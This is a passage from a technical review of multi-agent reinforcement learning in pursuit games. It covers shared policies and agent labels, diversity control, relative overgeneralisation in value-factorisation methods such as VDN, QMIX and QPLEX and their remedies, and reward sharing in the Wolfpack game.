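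The limit applies to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two sets of probabilities are. Gupta and colleagues set it at 0.01, averaged over observations. A pursuer that took its five moves equally often could therefore raise the probability of one of them from 20% to about 26% in a single update. The limit helps even a lone learner, because the advantages describe how well actions worked under the old policy. It probably helps more in a team with a shared network, where one update changes every partner's behaviour at once.

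Gupta and colleagues also trained a shared network with DQN, a form of Q-learning that reuses stored experience, and it did worse on Pursuit. They suspect that the stored experience went out of date as the partners' behavior changed, but did not test this. Ape-X DQN later did best on Pursuit in the PettingZoo tests, so their result doesn't rule out Q-learning for the game.

After training, each pursuer can run its own copy of the network, so this is centralised training with decentralised execution.

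### Against a central controller and separate networks

On the standard 16×16 board, Gupta and colleagues compared the shared network with a central controller that received all eight pursuers' observations and chose all eight moves, and with a team in which each pursuer trained its own network.

A central controller that treats every combination of moves as a separate choice needs |A|ⁿ outputs, where |A| is the number of moves open to one pursuer and n is the number of pursuers. For eight pursuers with five moves each, that is the 390,625 joint moves mentioned earlier. Gupta and colleagues avoided this by having the controller choose each pursuer's move independently once it has seen all the observations:

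P(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) = P(a₁) × P(a₂) × … × P(aₙ)

The network then needs only n|A| outputs, which is 40 for this team. The controller can no longer use a single random draw to decide which of two pursuers goes north and which goes west, but this matters little because it sees both pursuers and can assign the sides without randomizing. The input is a bigger obstacle, because the number of possible joint observations still grows exponentially with team size.

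The shared network and the separate networks both did better than the central controller. In principle, the controller could have copied either team's behavior by basing each pursuer's move on that pursuer's observation alone. It therefore had enough information to match them, and the most likely explanation for its worse performance is that it was harder to train. Amato's remark that central critics often bring no improvement is consistent with this.

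Gupta and colleagues preferred the shared network to separate ones because it scaled best. With eight pursuers, 1,000 steps of play give a shared network 8,000 moves to learn from, while each separate network gets 1,000. Separate networks also take more memory and computation as the team grows.

They then compared the shared network with a more traditional planner on a 5×5 grid with an obstacle in the middle, where two pursuers had to land on the same evader. The planner improved one pursuer's policy while holding the other fixed, then switched, and continued until neither could improve. Over 100 simulations, PS-TRPO earned an average return of 9.36 (standard error 0.52) and the planner 9.29 (standard error 0.65), so the two did about equally well. Both may have settled in a poor equilibrium, so this does not prove that either found the best policy.

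The largest test put 200 pursuers on a 128×128 grid and required at least 16 of them for each capture. Each pursuer's input was a 21×21 area in four layers, or 1,764 numbers. A plain network did poorly, but a convolutional network, which detects the same local patterns anywhere in an image, learned to make captures.

This is good evidence that sharing a policy can work for a large team, but weak evidence that it works for surrounding an evader. In both the 5×5 and the 128×128 tests, the pursuers had to gather on the evader's own cell, which suits pursuers that share a policy because they tend to move the same way when their observations are similar. The standard game on the 16×16 board is more informative because the pursuers had to occupy four different cells. They still formed groups of four, although they were not programmed to.

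### Four pursuers and four sides

It is hard for a shared policy to send pursuers to different sides of an evader. A deterministic policy gives one action for each observation, so if four pursuers are on the same cell with the same view of the evader, it sends all four to the same side.

Random choice helps only a little. If each pursuer picks the north, east, south and west sides with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄, the chance that the four cover all the sides is

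24 × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

because there are 24 ways to assign four pursuers to four sides. This is largest when every probability is ¼, which gives the chance of about 9.4% worked out earlier. More training cannot improve on that for a single attempt, as long as the pursuers have identical observations and choose independently.

*Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok, 2024) reports a similar failure. Four agents started in the middle of an open space with four pieces of food around them. The best plan was for each agent to go to a different piece. Agents with one shared policy all went to the same piece, then moved on to the next. Agents with separate networks learned to split up, but by the end of training two of them still sometimes went for the same food.

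Pursuers can break the tie if they stand in different places. A shared rule such as "take the side nearest to you" can then send them to different sides of the evader. Two pursuers that approach from the west will both choose the west side under this rule, but if they can see each other, the policy can send the more northerly one to the north side. In Pursuit, the 7×7 view includes other pursuers, so a pursuer close to an evader usually has the information it needs.

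Memory also helps. Suppose the evader stays still and the four pursuers choose sides again after every failed attempt. If they all choose afresh each time, they need 10.7 attempts on average. If a pursuer that is alone on a side stays there and the others choose among the remaining sides, the average falls to 3.1. All four still follow the same policy, but they can act differently under it because chance has given them different histories.

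The third way is agent indication, in which the designer adds an identity label to each agent's observation. The label is usually a row of zeros with a single 1 in the agent's place. Pursuer 1 can then learn to go north, pursuer 2 east, and so on, even if all four start on the same cell. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds such labels to a shared Q-network so that agents can take on different roles.

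A fixed assignment works less well when there are more pursuers than sides to cover. If a designer assigned two of eight pursuers to each side, only 16 of the 70 possible groups of four (23%) would cover all four sides of an evader, so the pursuers would still have to look at where the others were. Gupta and colleagues gave their pursuers both a number and a view of nearby partners but did not test either alone, so it is unclear which the groups of four depended on.

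### What a label guarantees

Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a shared policy with labels can do anything that separate policies can. Suppose a team has a separate policy πᵢ for each agent i. Without labels, two agents may have the same observation o and need different actions, which a single policy cannot provide. With labels, their observations become (o, 1) and (o, 2), which are different inputs. One can then define a single policy

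π((o, i), a) = πᵢ(o, a)

Given an agent's label, the shared policy can act as that agent's own policy would have. It can therefore reproduce any set of separate policies, including the optimal ones.

Terry and colleagues extend the argument to agents with different sensors or moves. A designer can pad shorter observations with zeros to match the longest, and ignore outputs that an agent cannot use. Fast pursuers with few sensors could then share a network with slow pursuers that have many.

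The proof shows that a suitable shared policy exists, which is weaker than their claim that agent indication "allows for convergence to optimal policies". It involves no learning algorithm and no limit on the size of the policy, which could be a huge table with a separate section for each agent. A real network has a fixed number of weights, which start at random values. In Pursuit, a label for eight pursuers adds eight numbers to the 147 that describe the view, and the network has to learn during training that these eight should sometimes change the action completely. The central controller in Gupta and colleagues' comparison could also represent good policies but did not learn them.

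According to *Graph-Based Inference and Topology-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Railway Network Management* (2026), labels make training considerably more stable when the team is fixed, but have the further drawback of tying the network to one team size, because the input has one place per agent.

### When agents need different skills

*Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues, 2021) tested whether labels are enough in practice. In one game, each agent must move to the landmark of its own colour but cannot see that colour. Its label therefore gives it all the information it needs, provided the network learns which label goes with which landmark. In another game, robots deliver shelves in a warehouse and are rewarded only for bringing a requested shelf of the right colour to its destination.

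They compared separate networks, a shared network without labels, a shared network with labels, and their own method, selective parameter sharing, which gives each group of similar agents its own network. The table lists the average of the best returns each method reached, and higher is better in every row.

| Game | Separate networks | Shared, no labels | Shared, with labels | One network per group |
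|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, 30 agents, 5 colours | −401 | −1,438 | −547 | −372 |
| Same, with different sensors for each colour | −398 | −1,423 | −948 | −374 |
| Warehouse, 4 robots | 2.9 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 7.0 |
| Warehouse, 8 robots | 0.3 | 0.6 | 10.4 | 20.9 |
| Warehouse, 16 robots | 0.3 | 1.0 | 21.3 | 32.3 |

Labels helped a great deal in the landmark games, but the shared network still did worse than separate networks. Christianos and colleagues let the number of weights grow in proportion to the number of colours, and the labelled network still failed to learn the task properly. They conclude that agents with different tasks interfered with each other's learning, and that capacity was not the problem.

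With eight or sixteen robots in the warehouse, however, a shared network with labels did much better than separate networks, though its results varied widely from run to run. Rewards there are rare, and the separate networks learned almost nothing, while the shared network learned from every robot's successes. Each pursuer would also see very few successes in a surround game that rewards only captures, so sharing may help most when the designer gives no extra reward for touching.

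Selective sharing did best or close to best in every row, but it would not solve the problem of the four sides. The method lets the agents act at random, trains a model to predict each agent's next observation and reward, and groups the agents that the model treats alike. Identical pursuers have the same moves and rewards, so they would all end up in one group and share one network. Christianos and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the case of identical agents that need different roles to future work. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes remeasuring the differences between agents at intervals during training and regrouping them accordingly, which could at least pick up roles that emerge later.

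*Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) questions whether interference is the right explanation. It studies a policy that has to behave differently in successive phases of a task. The shared policy performed worse as the number of phases grew, and adding weights did not help and sometimes hurt, much as Christianos and colleagues had found. But tests for destructive updates, in which learning one phase undoes what the policy learned for another, did not explain the decline. The paper attributes it instead to gradient dilution, in which an update that has to serve many phases improves each one less.

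If four roles need unrelated changes to the weights, all of the same size, the combined update points 60 degrees away from each of them. With nine roles, the angle is about 71 degrees. The changes don't cancel each other, but each role gets only part of the change it needs. The experiments varied phases, not agents, so it is uncertain whether this also explains failures among agents. The effect may still matter for pursuit, since a single pursuer may have to search, approach and then hold a side, and these tasks could act as phases too.

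The effect of sharing also depends on how alike the agents are. In *Prism* (2026), one shared network outperformed separate networks in StarCraft battles, where it learned more from the same amount of experience. Separate networks did better when each agent controlled a different part of one simulated robot, such as its front or hind legs. Those agents all received the same observation, so at least part of the shared network's difficulty may have been the same one pursuers would face when they occupy a single cell.

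### When it pays for pursuers to differ

Pursuers fall between these cases because they have identical bodies but must take different positions to surround an evader. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, give a way to work out from the reward alone whether a team gains when its members act differently from one another. They divide the team's job into tasks, give each task a score that depends on the agents' efforts, and combine the scores into one reward. The gain from diversity is the best reward the team can get when its members may act differently, minus the best it can get when they must all act the same.

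Two pursuers and two evaders are enough to illustrate this. Suppose each pursuer chooses one evader and catches it.

| The team earns | Both choose the same evader | Each chooses a different one | Gain from diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if both evaders are caught | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ½ for each evader caught | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| 1 if at least one evader is caught | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 if both pursuers catch the same evader | 1 | 0 | 0 |

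Amir and colleagues prove a more general version. If a task's score rises when the same total effort comes from fewer agents, a diverse team can outscore a uniform one, except where a uniform team does best by putting everyone on a single task. If the score never rises this way, diversity gives no advantage. They then trained two pursuers against two evaders that followed fixed rules in a field of obstacles. Separate networks outperformed a shared one under the rewards for which the theory predicted it, and not under the others.

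The same test applies to a surround, with the four sides of an evader as four tasks. Each side needs only one pursuer, and the capture counts only if all four sides are filled. A team whose members all choose the same side earns 0, while a team that spreads out earns 1, so the gain from diversity is as large as possible. But a good surround policy must also make the pursuers agree on which evader to surround, because four pursuers that each pick a different evader catch nothing. In the test with 200 pursuers, all 16 members of a group needed the same evader and the same cell, so diversity within the group could not help.

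Pursuers don't necessarily need separate networks. In another game, where agents had to reach several goals, Amir and colleagues gradually let agents with a shared network sense more of each other. The agents began to behave differently from one another, and the advantage of separate networks disappeared. This fits the results in Pursuit, where pursuers with a shared network could see nearby partners and learned to form groups of four.

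### Forcing pursuers to differ

Pursuers that share a policy can behave differently from one another if they see their partners, but training may still not produce different behaviour. Bettini and colleagues tested this in a game of tag in which two pursuers shared a reward of 1 for every step that either of them touched an evader. Every player could see all the others' positions. The evader learned to escape for the first 3 million frames of training, and then its policy stayed fixed.

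Pursuers with a shared policy and pursuers that could learn different policies earned similar rewards. Both teams ran straight at the evader. The pursuers that could learn different policies still behaved almost alike, so the shared network was not the main obstacle here.

Bettini and colleagues then forced the two pursuers apart. Their method, Diversity Control (DiCo), builds each agent's policy from a part that all agents share and a deviation of its own:

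πᵢ(o) = π_shared(o) + (D_target / D_current) × deviationᵢ(o)

D measures how differently the agents would act given the same observation, averaged over many observations and all pairs of agents. If the two pursuers' deviations differ by 0.2 and the target is 0.6, the method multiplies the deviations by three. The pursuers therefore have to differ by the chosen amount, but training determines the situations in which they differ. The reward stays the same, unlike in methods that give agents a bonus for being different.

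Without a diversity target, the pursuers reached a diversity of about 0.3, and fixing it at 0.3 did not change the reward. Setting the target to 0.6 almost doubled the reward. *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that in some games one pursuer learned to follow the evader closely while the other took a longer route and cut it off. In others, one lured the evader into a corner while its partner blocked the ways out.

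Pursuers need these roles to surround a target, and the roles emerged in a game where a single pursuer could score alone. But the method does not identify the right amount of diversity, and a poor choice can make a team perform worse. In a version of a navigation task where both agents had to reach the same goal, forced diversity only hindered them.

Finding the right diversity target can take a lot of computation. *Optimizing Team Behavior via Extremum-seeking Control in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes adjusting the target during training, and compares this with a search over nine fixed values. The search needs a separate run of 12 million frames for each value, or 108 million in all. The tests use three agents that navigate to goals or balance a package together, so they don't show whether the method would find a good target for pursuers. A surround may be harder to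 tune because the team needs very little diversity while it crosses the board towards one evader, but a great deal when it closes the ring.

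## Penalties for hunting alone and teams that stop hunting

In Pursuit, pursuers lose only time when a surround fails. In the game used in *Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2020), two pursuers must catch an evader together, and the whole team receives a penalty if one tries alone. If the penalty is large enough, several well-known learning methods produce teams that never try to catch anything.

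Eight pursuers hunt eight randomly moving evaders on a 10×10 grid. Each pursuer sees the 5×5 square around itself. On each step, it can move in one of four directions, stay where it is, or try to catch an adjacent evader. When two pursuers next to the same evader try to catch it on the same step, the team earns 10, and the evader and both pursuers leave the grid. The game ends when no pursuers are left or after 200 steps. Because each capture uses up two pursuers, the team can earn at most 40, from four captures, and it earns 0 if it never tries to catch an evader.

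### When an attempt is worth the risk

Suppose a capture earns r, a lone attempt costs p, and the partner joins in with probability q. The expected reward for an attempt is

qr − (1 − q)p

which is positive only if q > p / (r + p). With a reward of 10 and a penalty of 2, the partner has to join in more than one time in six.

Waiting has a cost too, because the team also pays when the partner tries alone. Its expected reward is −qp, so an attempt is better than waiting if

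q > p / (r + 2p)

This bar is slightly lower.

| Penalty | An attempt earns more than 0 if the partner joins in more than | An attempt is better than waiting if the partner joins in more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 8.3% |
| 1.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 25.0% |

Early in training, the partners act at random. A pursuer beside an evader in the open has five possible actions, since it cannot step onto the evader's cell. A partner already beside the same evader therefore joins in 20% of the time, which is often enough for attempts to gain reward on average at a penalty of 2, but not at 5. But if the other seven pursuers are scattered at random, there is only about a 20% chance that at least one of them is on another side of the evader. An attempt then succeeds only about 4% of the time and, at a penalty of 2, loses about 1.5 on average.

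A pursuer can see whether a partner is in place, so it could learn to attempt a catch only when one is. But an untrained network does not treat the two situations differently, so it probably first learns to avoid catch attempts in general.

Once that happens, the evidence gets worse, because the partners now try to catch only when they explore. Under ε-greedy exploration, a partner beside the evader joins in with probability ε/5. At a penalty of 2, that probability exceeds the lower bar only while ε is above 0.71. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, lowered ε from 1 to 0.05 over 50,000 steps. On that schedule, ε falls below 0.71 after about 15,000 steps, or 75 full-length games. From then on, a pursuer whose partners avoid catching learns to avoid it even when a partner is beside the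 evader. When ε reaches 0.05, two pursuers beside the same evader both try on only one step in 10,000, and they make 198 lone attempts for every capture.

Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation. A team settles on a safe but poor action because the good joint action looks bad when averaged over the partners' exploratory moves. The result is a Nash equilibrium, as is idling in Pursuit without a touch reward. The problem is hard to spot in the learning curve, because an untrained team loses points through lone attempts and its return rises to 0 as the team stops hunting.

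### One value for each pursuer

A learner could avoid the averaging by keeping a separate value for every joint action, but eight pursuers with six actions each have 1,679,616 of them. Splitting the team's value into one part per pursuer, known as value factorisation, avoids this. Value decomposition networks (VDN) use the plain sum shown earlier, and QMIX is the looser version, in which a rise in one part never lowers the total. With either method, a pursuer's ranking of its actions cannot depend on what its partners do on the same step. Here it should, as the rewards for two pursuers beside one evader show:

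| | Partner catches | Partner waits |
|---|---|---|
| Catch | 10 | −2 |
| Wait | −2 | 0 |

QMIX cannot represent this table. If it ranks catching above waiting, the top row must be at least as high as the bottom row in both columns, but in the second column −2 is below 0. If it ranks waiting higher, it gets the first column wrong. VDN is a special case of QMIX, so it cannot represent the table either.

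A method that cannot represent the rewards may still choose the right action, depending on which experiences it gives the most weight. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Weighted QMIX* that QMIX in effect weights each joint action by how often the exploring agents take it. The same applies to VDN. The table below gives the sum that best fits the rewards when each pursuer tries to catch half the time and when each tries a tenth of the time.

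| Joint action | True reward | VDN's estimate, catching half the time | VDN's estimate, catching a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both catch | 10 | 6.5 | −1.34 |
| One catches | −2 | 1.5 | −0.74 |
| Both wait | 0 | −3.5 | −0.14 |

VDN ranks a joint capture highest when pursuers attempt captures often, even though its value estimates are wrong. It ranks a joint capture lowest once each pursuer attempts a capture less than one time in seven, the 14.3% calculated above, because VDN gives each pursuer the same average over its partner's actions. By the same calculation, an ideal version of QMIX would keep the right ranking until attempts fell to about 5%.

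More exploration does not always help. Tao and colleagues give an example with three actions:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| B | −12 | 3 | 0 |
| C | −12 | 0 | 5 |

Even if the pair tries all nine combinations equally often and training finds the best possible fit, QMIX assigns a value of −8 to two A's and 5 to two C's. The average squared error of this fit is 36.2, while the best fit that ranks two A's highest has an error of 45.6. Rashid and colleagues make the same argument with a table that has zeros in place of the 3 and the 5, but their example does not work, because the misleading fit they print has a total squared error of 400, while a fit that gives two A's their true value of 8 and every other combination −6 has a total of 288.

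### Results at each penalty

Böhmer and colleagues trained each method eight times. Without a penalty, VDN did as well as their own method. VDN became less reliable as the penalty grew and failed completely at 1.5. At a penalty of 2, VDN, QMIX and independent Q-learning all ended with a return of 0. Later studies repeated the game with other methods and harder settings. *CURO* (Shi, Liu and Peng, 2022), for example, includes a version that needs three pursuers for each capture.

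| Method | No penalty | Penalty 2 | Penalty 2, three captors | Penalty 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | Learns | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| QPLEX | Learns | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Weighted QMIX | Learns | Learns | Fails | Fails |
| Coordination graph with all pairs linked | Learns | Learns | – | – |
| QMIX with CURO | – | Learns | Learns | – |
| Multi-round factorisation | Learns | Learns | – | Learns |

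QPLEX's failure at a penalty of 2 is the most informative, because limits on what it can represent don't explain it. Like VDN and QMIX, QPLEX splits the team's value into parts, but it can represent any set of joint values, including the table that VDN and QMIX cannot represent. Shi and colleagues attribute the failure to exploration. A method that could represent the right values may still take far too long to learn them if it can find a joint capture only when several pursuers make the right random move at once.

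Tao and colleagues offer a second explanation, which applies even when exploration is not the obstacle. They call a joint action a stable point if, once the team prefers it, further training does not change that preference. In QPLEX, some poor joint actions are stable points, so a team that starts from one stays there. They give a payoff table where QPLEX can get stuck like this but QMIX easily finds the best action. The two explanations can combine in the hunting game, where early lone attempts push the team towards waiting and a stable point could then keep it there.

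Methods that learn policies directly can also fail when hunting alone is penalized. Rashid and colleagues tested two actor-critic methods, MADDPG and MASAC, at a penalty of 2, and neither earned a positive return.

### Valuing actions in pairs

Böhmer and colleagues' remedy is a coordination graph, which links pursuers in pairs and gives each pair a value of its own:

Q(team) = average of Qᵢ(aᵢ) over all pursuers + average of Qᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) over all linked pairs

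Each pair of pursuers has one value for both catching and another for one catching alone, so failed solo attempts no longer lower the estimate for a joint capture. Linking every pursuer to every other gives 28 pairs, each with a table of 36 values. One shared network produces all the tables, and Böhmer and colleagues found that learning was very slow without this sharing.

The pursuers can no longer choose their actions separately, because each one's best action depends on what the others do. Instead, they pass messages along the links. For each action a neighbour might take, a pursuer sends the best total that it and the pursuers behind it could achieve. After several rounds, each pursuer picks the action with the highest total.

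At a penalty of 2, every run solved the game when all pairs of pursuers were linked. When the links formed a ring, a line or a star, some runs came close to the best possible return and others ended at 0. Böhmer and colleagues suggest that in the failed runs, only unlinked pairs made early captures. No pair value could represent these captures, and the team stopped trying before a linked pair made one.

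With the graph, the pursuers must communicate while they hunt, so they lose the fully decentralised execution that VDN and QMIX allow. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the team's size. If a capture took three pursuers, the graph might need trios instead of pairs, and a team of eight has 56 possible trios, each with 216 combinations of actions.

Some of the graph's advantage in other games comes from communication. In a second game by Böhmer and colleagues, one pursuer could catch an evader alone, but a coin toss on every step decided whether a catch gave a reward of 1 or -1. Only a pursuer near one corner of the grid could see the result. Linked pursuers could use a teammate's view of that corner, while pursuers with separate policies had to herd evaders towards it. Communication probably matters less in the game with the penalty, because two pursuers beside the same evader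 can already see each other.

### Giving successes more weight

Weighted QMIX leaves the pursuers' choices decentralised and changes how much each error counts during training. The simpler of its two versions gives an experience full weight if its outcome was better than the current estimate, and a weight of α, between 0 and 1, if not. Rashid and colleagues also train a second, unrestricted network to estimate the team's value. The pursuers do not need this network after training.

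The effect is easiest to see for one pursuer whose attempts succeed 4% of the time. Its estimate v settles where the weighted errors cancel:

0.04 × (10 − v) + 0.96 × α × (−p − v) = 0

| Penalty p | Estimate with all experiences equal (α = 1) | Estimate with α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | −4.4 | −0.6 |

At a penalty of 2, the weighting makes an attempt look worthwhile, so the pursuers keep trying and have a chance to learn when a partner will join in. At a penalty of 5, the same α is too large to do this. Tao and colleagues used an α of 0.1 and found that Weighted QMIX coped with moderate penalties but not with a penalty of 5. The calculation leaves out most of the algorithm, so its agreement with their result is only suggestive.

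A smaller α would tolerate larger penalties but make the estimates for most other actions less accurate. A small α is also not certain to work. Rashid and colleagues prove that the best joint action gets the highest fitted value if α is small enough, but Tao and colleagues give a payoff table where training moves away from the best joint action whatever α is. This is probably because a slightly worse joint action can tie with the best one in the fitted values, and pursuers that choose separately may settle on the worse one.

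Weighted QMIX can also do worse than ordinary QMIX. On the StarCraft map *corridor*, only ordinary QMIX with extra exploration won any battles. Weighted QMIX did much better there after Rashid and colleagues changed the design of the second network.

### Starting without the penalty

CURO, a method by Shi and colleagues, first trains the pursuers without the penalty for hunting alone. Once they hunt well, it adds the penalty and continues training from the same network. If the team still fails, CURO trains it with an intermediate penalty before trying the full one again. In the hunting game, one stage without the penalty was enough.

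The team also keeps its replay buffer, a store of past games that it continues to learn from. This turned out to be important because a team that keeps only its trained network starts the harder game hunting well but can quickly learn from the new penalties to stop. The old games continue to provide examples of joint captures while new games gradually replace them. They also record lone attempts with a reward of 0, which is wrong for the new game but delays the point at which the team starts to rate catching as a bad action.

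CURO changes the reward only during training, whereas the touch reward in Pursuit remains part of the game. The second stage is necessary because a team trained without a penalty has no reason to avoid lone attempts.

CURO and Weighted QMIX both solved the original game at a penalty of 2. Shi and colleagues then required three pursuers for each capture and put 16 pursuers and 16 evaders on a 16×16 grid. If two partners are already in place and act at random, both join the capture only 4% of the time, far below the threshold. Only QMIX trained with CURO learned this game, while QMIX alone, QPLEX and Weighted QMIX learned nothing useful. Because the number of pursuers needed per capture, the team size and the grid all changed at once, it is uncertain which change made Weighted QMIX fail.

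The method depends on a penalty that the designer can turn down. Shi and colleagues name this as its main limitation.

### Raising the penalty to five

Tao and colleagues tested penalties of 0, 2 and 5 for hunting alone. All the methods did well with no penalty. As the penalty rose, most of the older methods stopped trying to catch the prey and ended with returns near 0. Tao and colleagues' own method did best at all three penalties.

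Their multi-round factorisation asks the pursuers to choose more than once before they act. In the example with actions A, B and C, the first round might settle on two C's, worth 5. The second round subtracts 5 from every value and replaces anything negative with 0. Two A's are then worth 3 and everything else is worth 0:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

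The −12 values are gone, so the best joint action no longer appears risky. The process stops when a new round brings no improvement, and the pursuers then take the best action found. At the highest penalty, the final action came from the second round in nearly half of all decisions, compared with 30% with no penalty.

As with the coordination graph, the pursuers need shared information while they play. They must also try the good joint action before the method can identify it. Tao and colleagues tested the method on random payoff tables for five agents with eight actions each, where only eight of the 32,768 joint actions had positive payoffs. It did better than the other methods but no longer reliably found the best action.

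This study is also a useful check on the earlier ones, several of which share authors. Whiteson worked on both coordination graphs and Weighted QMIX, and Peng on both Weighted QMIX and CURO. Tao and colleagues, a separate group, also found that QPLEX failed at a penalty of 2 while Weighted QMIX did not. They ran the other groups' published code, so the replication is not fully independent. They also describe a slightly different rule, under which a pursuer must stand on the evader's cell to catch it.

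### A general weakness or a made-to-order trap?

Böhmer and colleagues built the game to produce relative overgeneralisation, so the failures of VDN and QMIX are unsurprising. Both methods do well when the penalty is 0, and also on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a standard set of battles between small armies. Böhmer and colleagues found that coordination graphs did about as well as VDN on almost all the StarCraft maps they tried, and concluded that relative overgeneralisation very probably does not occur in that benchmark.

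Tao and colleagues explain why. In one of these battles, the maximum return is 1,000, of which 750 comes from damage to the enemy. A soldier that picks the wrong target for one step loses the team very little, and its best target is usually a good choice whatever the others do. But in pursuit, trying to catch the prey at the wrong moment brings a penalty instead of a reward of 10.

But the StarCraft benchmark is not neutral either. According to Shi and colleagues, its designers chose the reward with QMIX in mind, which rewards damage to the enemy but does not penalize the team's own losses. When Shi and colleagues weighted both sides' losses equally, QMIX and QPLEX learned nothing useful on any of four maps. Weighted QMIX won every battle on one map and failed on the other three, while QMIX trained with CURO won nearly all its battles on all four. The CURO teams also took less damage than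 QMIX teams trained without the penalty, so a designer may want to keep a penalty even if it makes learning harder.

The evidence from simulated robots is weaker. Several agents controlled parts of one robot, and Shi and colleagues multiplied the penalty for moving backwards by 30 or 100. HATRPO, a policy-gradient method, was badly affected in some of these tests, but HAPPO, a closely related method, was much less affected. Tests with such large multipliers provide little evidence of how often the problem arises in ordinary robot tasks.

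In *Action-Graph Policies*, Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026) attribute the weakness instead to agents having to choose their actions separately. In one of their games, the two agents with the highest private signals must act while the other four do not. If all six follow the same rule and see only their own signals, they succeed at most 33% of the time. VDN, QMIX and several other methods stayed near that level, while agents that shared information about their possible actions succeeded 96% of the time. The gap persisted when the game also penalized agents with similar signals for acting together.

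That limit does not explain why VDN and QMIX fail in the hunting game, because good separate policies exist there and the two methods do not learn them. Two pursuers beside the same evader can see each other, so both can follow the rule "catch if a partner is also next to the evader" without communicating. Weighted QMIX and CURO both produced successful teams whose members chose their actions separately.

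The same weakness arises with any action that is rewarded only when partners join in and leaves the agent worse off when they do not. The penalty need not be explicit. In Pursuit, a pursuer that leaves an evader it is touching to help with a surround gives up a small, certain reward for a larger one that depends on its partners. The hunting game cannot show how often such losses are large enough to stop a team from learning, because its designers chose the penalty.

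A simple test for a team that has stopped hunting is to retrain it without the penalty. If captures return, the pursuers were able to coordinate and the penalty had kept them from learning how. The test is harder to run when the penalty for a lone attempt comes from the chase itself, for example when a pursuer that strikes too early scares the evader away.

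## Wolfpack and simulated hunts: dividing the reward for a catch

If one pursuer can make a catch alone, a team can catch many evaders without teamwork. Pursuers that each run at the nearest evader will often arrive together, which can look like a joint hunt. eLife's *What does it take to hunt together?* reserves "collaborative hunting" for groups whose members take on distinct, coordinated roles rather than doing the same thing at the same time. By this definition, each pursuer in a learning team should adapt to what its partners do, and the team should catch more as a result. In simulations, researchers can study this by changing who gets the reward for a catch and seeing whether the pursuers hunt differently.

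### A bonus for hunting in company

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced a grid world called Wolfpack. Two pursuers chase one evader, and either can catch it by touching it. When one does, every pursuer within a set distance of the evader, called the capture radius, receives a reward. If only one is in range, it receives r_lone. If both are in range, each receives a larger amount, r_team, because two wolves can defend a carcass that a lone wolf might lose to scavengers.

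A pursuer that reaches the evader first can therefore gain by waiting for its partner. With the usual discount of 0.99, a wait of n steps is worthwhile if

0.99ⁿ × r_team > r_lone

If r_team is twice r_lone, a pursuer should wait up to 68 steps for a partner that is sure to come. If the evader has a 5% chance of escaping on each step, the limit falls to 11 steps.

Each pursuer learned separately, with its own Q-network. Leibo and colleagues tracked the share of captures made by a lone pursuer. Every capture had one or two pursuers in range, so this share equals two minus the average number in range. An average of 1.7, for example, means that 30% of captures were lone. The share fell when r_team rose relative to r_lone or when the capture radius grew.

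The effect of the bonus is better evidence than the effect of the radius that the pursuers changed how they hunted. A wider radius counts partners that are farther from the evader, so it can lower the share even if no pursuer behaves differently. The area in range is a diamond of 13 cells at a radius of two and 85 cells at a radius of six. On a large board, a partner wandering at random would be in range more than six times as often at the larger radius.

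In some joint hunts, the pursuers found each other first and then went after the evader together. In the others, one pursuer found the evader and waited for its partner before making the catch. Both seem to be real cooperation, since a pursuer that ignored its partner would have no reason to look for it or wait.

Pursuers with larger networks made fewer lone captures. Leibo and colleagues explain that joint hunting is harder to learn because a pursuer has to take account of its partner. They found the opposite in Gathering, a game where two players collect apples and can temporarily knock each other out with a beam. Larger networks made those players more aggressive, because aiming at a rival is harder than picking apples. In both games, more capacity helped agents learn the harder behaviour, whether or not it was cooperative.

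A larger store of past experience also reduced lone captures, probably because it gave each pursuer more chances to learn how its partner moved. A higher discount factor increased lone captures, which is surprising because it should make pursuers more willing to wait for a partner. With r_team at twice r_lone, a pursuer with a discount of 0.9 should wait at most 6 steps, compared with 68 at 0.99. Leibo and colleagues explain the effect only for Gathering, where knocking out a rival brings more reward later. In Wolfpack, the effect may come from how the pursuers learn, since a higher discount factor gives them more reason to wait.

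### When a partner is a risk

Leibo and colleagues also estimated how much a pursuer could gain by cooperating. They treated policies trained with a high bonus and a wide radius as cooperative, and those trained with a low bonus and a narrow radius as lone hunters. They then paired the policies in every combination and averaged the rewards.

Such a game is a social dilemma if the pair does best when both cooperate but fear, greed or both give a player a reason not to. Fear is the worry that a partner will hunt alone and leave the cooperating player with nothing. Greed applies when a player earns more reward by hunting alone beside a cooperative partner than by cooperating too. The table gives standard textbook payoffs, not results from Wolfpack.

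| A player's payoff if | Stag Hunt | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| It cooperates and its partner does not | 0 | 1 | 0 |
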